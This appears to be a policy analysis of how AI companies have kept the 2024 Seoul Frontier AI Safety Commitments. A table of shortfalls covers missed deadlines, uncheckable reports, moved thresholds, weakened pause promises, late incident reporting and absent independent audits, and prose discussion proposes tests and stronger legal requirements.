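| Deadlines | Parties miss them without consequences | Eight of 20 signatories hadn't published a full framework ten months after the deadline |
| Reports | They contain nothing that anyone could check | The median framework scored 18% |
| Thresholds | Parties move them when a model gets close | Anthropic reworded its weapons threshold after a model met it literally |
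| Expensive promises | Parties drop them before they have to act | Four companies weakened promises to pause |
| Incidents | Governments first learn of them from the press, or months late | OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach |
| Audits | Nobody independent does them, or nobody ever fails | Almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests |
| Effect on behaviour | Parties do only what they had already planned | Mixed |
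| Risk | Nobody measured it at the start | No agreed starting measurement |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the commitments made there can't have caused those. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and several others published theirs in the last days before the February 2025 deadline. Some might have done so anyway because they expected regulation, but the timing strongly suggests that the deadline influenced their behaviour.

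Moving a threshold can be justified, because researchers may learn that the old one was in the wrong place. Reviewers can ask whether the company announced the change before its model got close to the threshold, and whether an outside expert agreed with the reason. Anthropic's rewording fails the first test. It also conflicts with the purpose of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which require companies to keep risks below "pre-defined thresholds".

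The weakened promises to pause are more serious. All four companies agreed in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own limits, and the agreement contains no exception for a company whose rivals continue. A company that now makes pausing depend on what its competitors do has probably departed from what it signed, even if it has not yet built a model that exceeds its limit.

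A reviewer could judge the content of a report by picking ten statements at random and asking what evidence would prove each one false. For example, an auditor could check the statement "Only 40 named employees can copy the model's weights" against the access records, but no evidence would clearly disprove "We take security seriously."

Judging by these results, the duty to publish a framework worked well enough for other governments to put it into law, with minimum requirements for the content. The promise to pause is weakening, and stricter reporting would only document that. Governments would instead have to negotiate a version that binds the main competitors at the same time.
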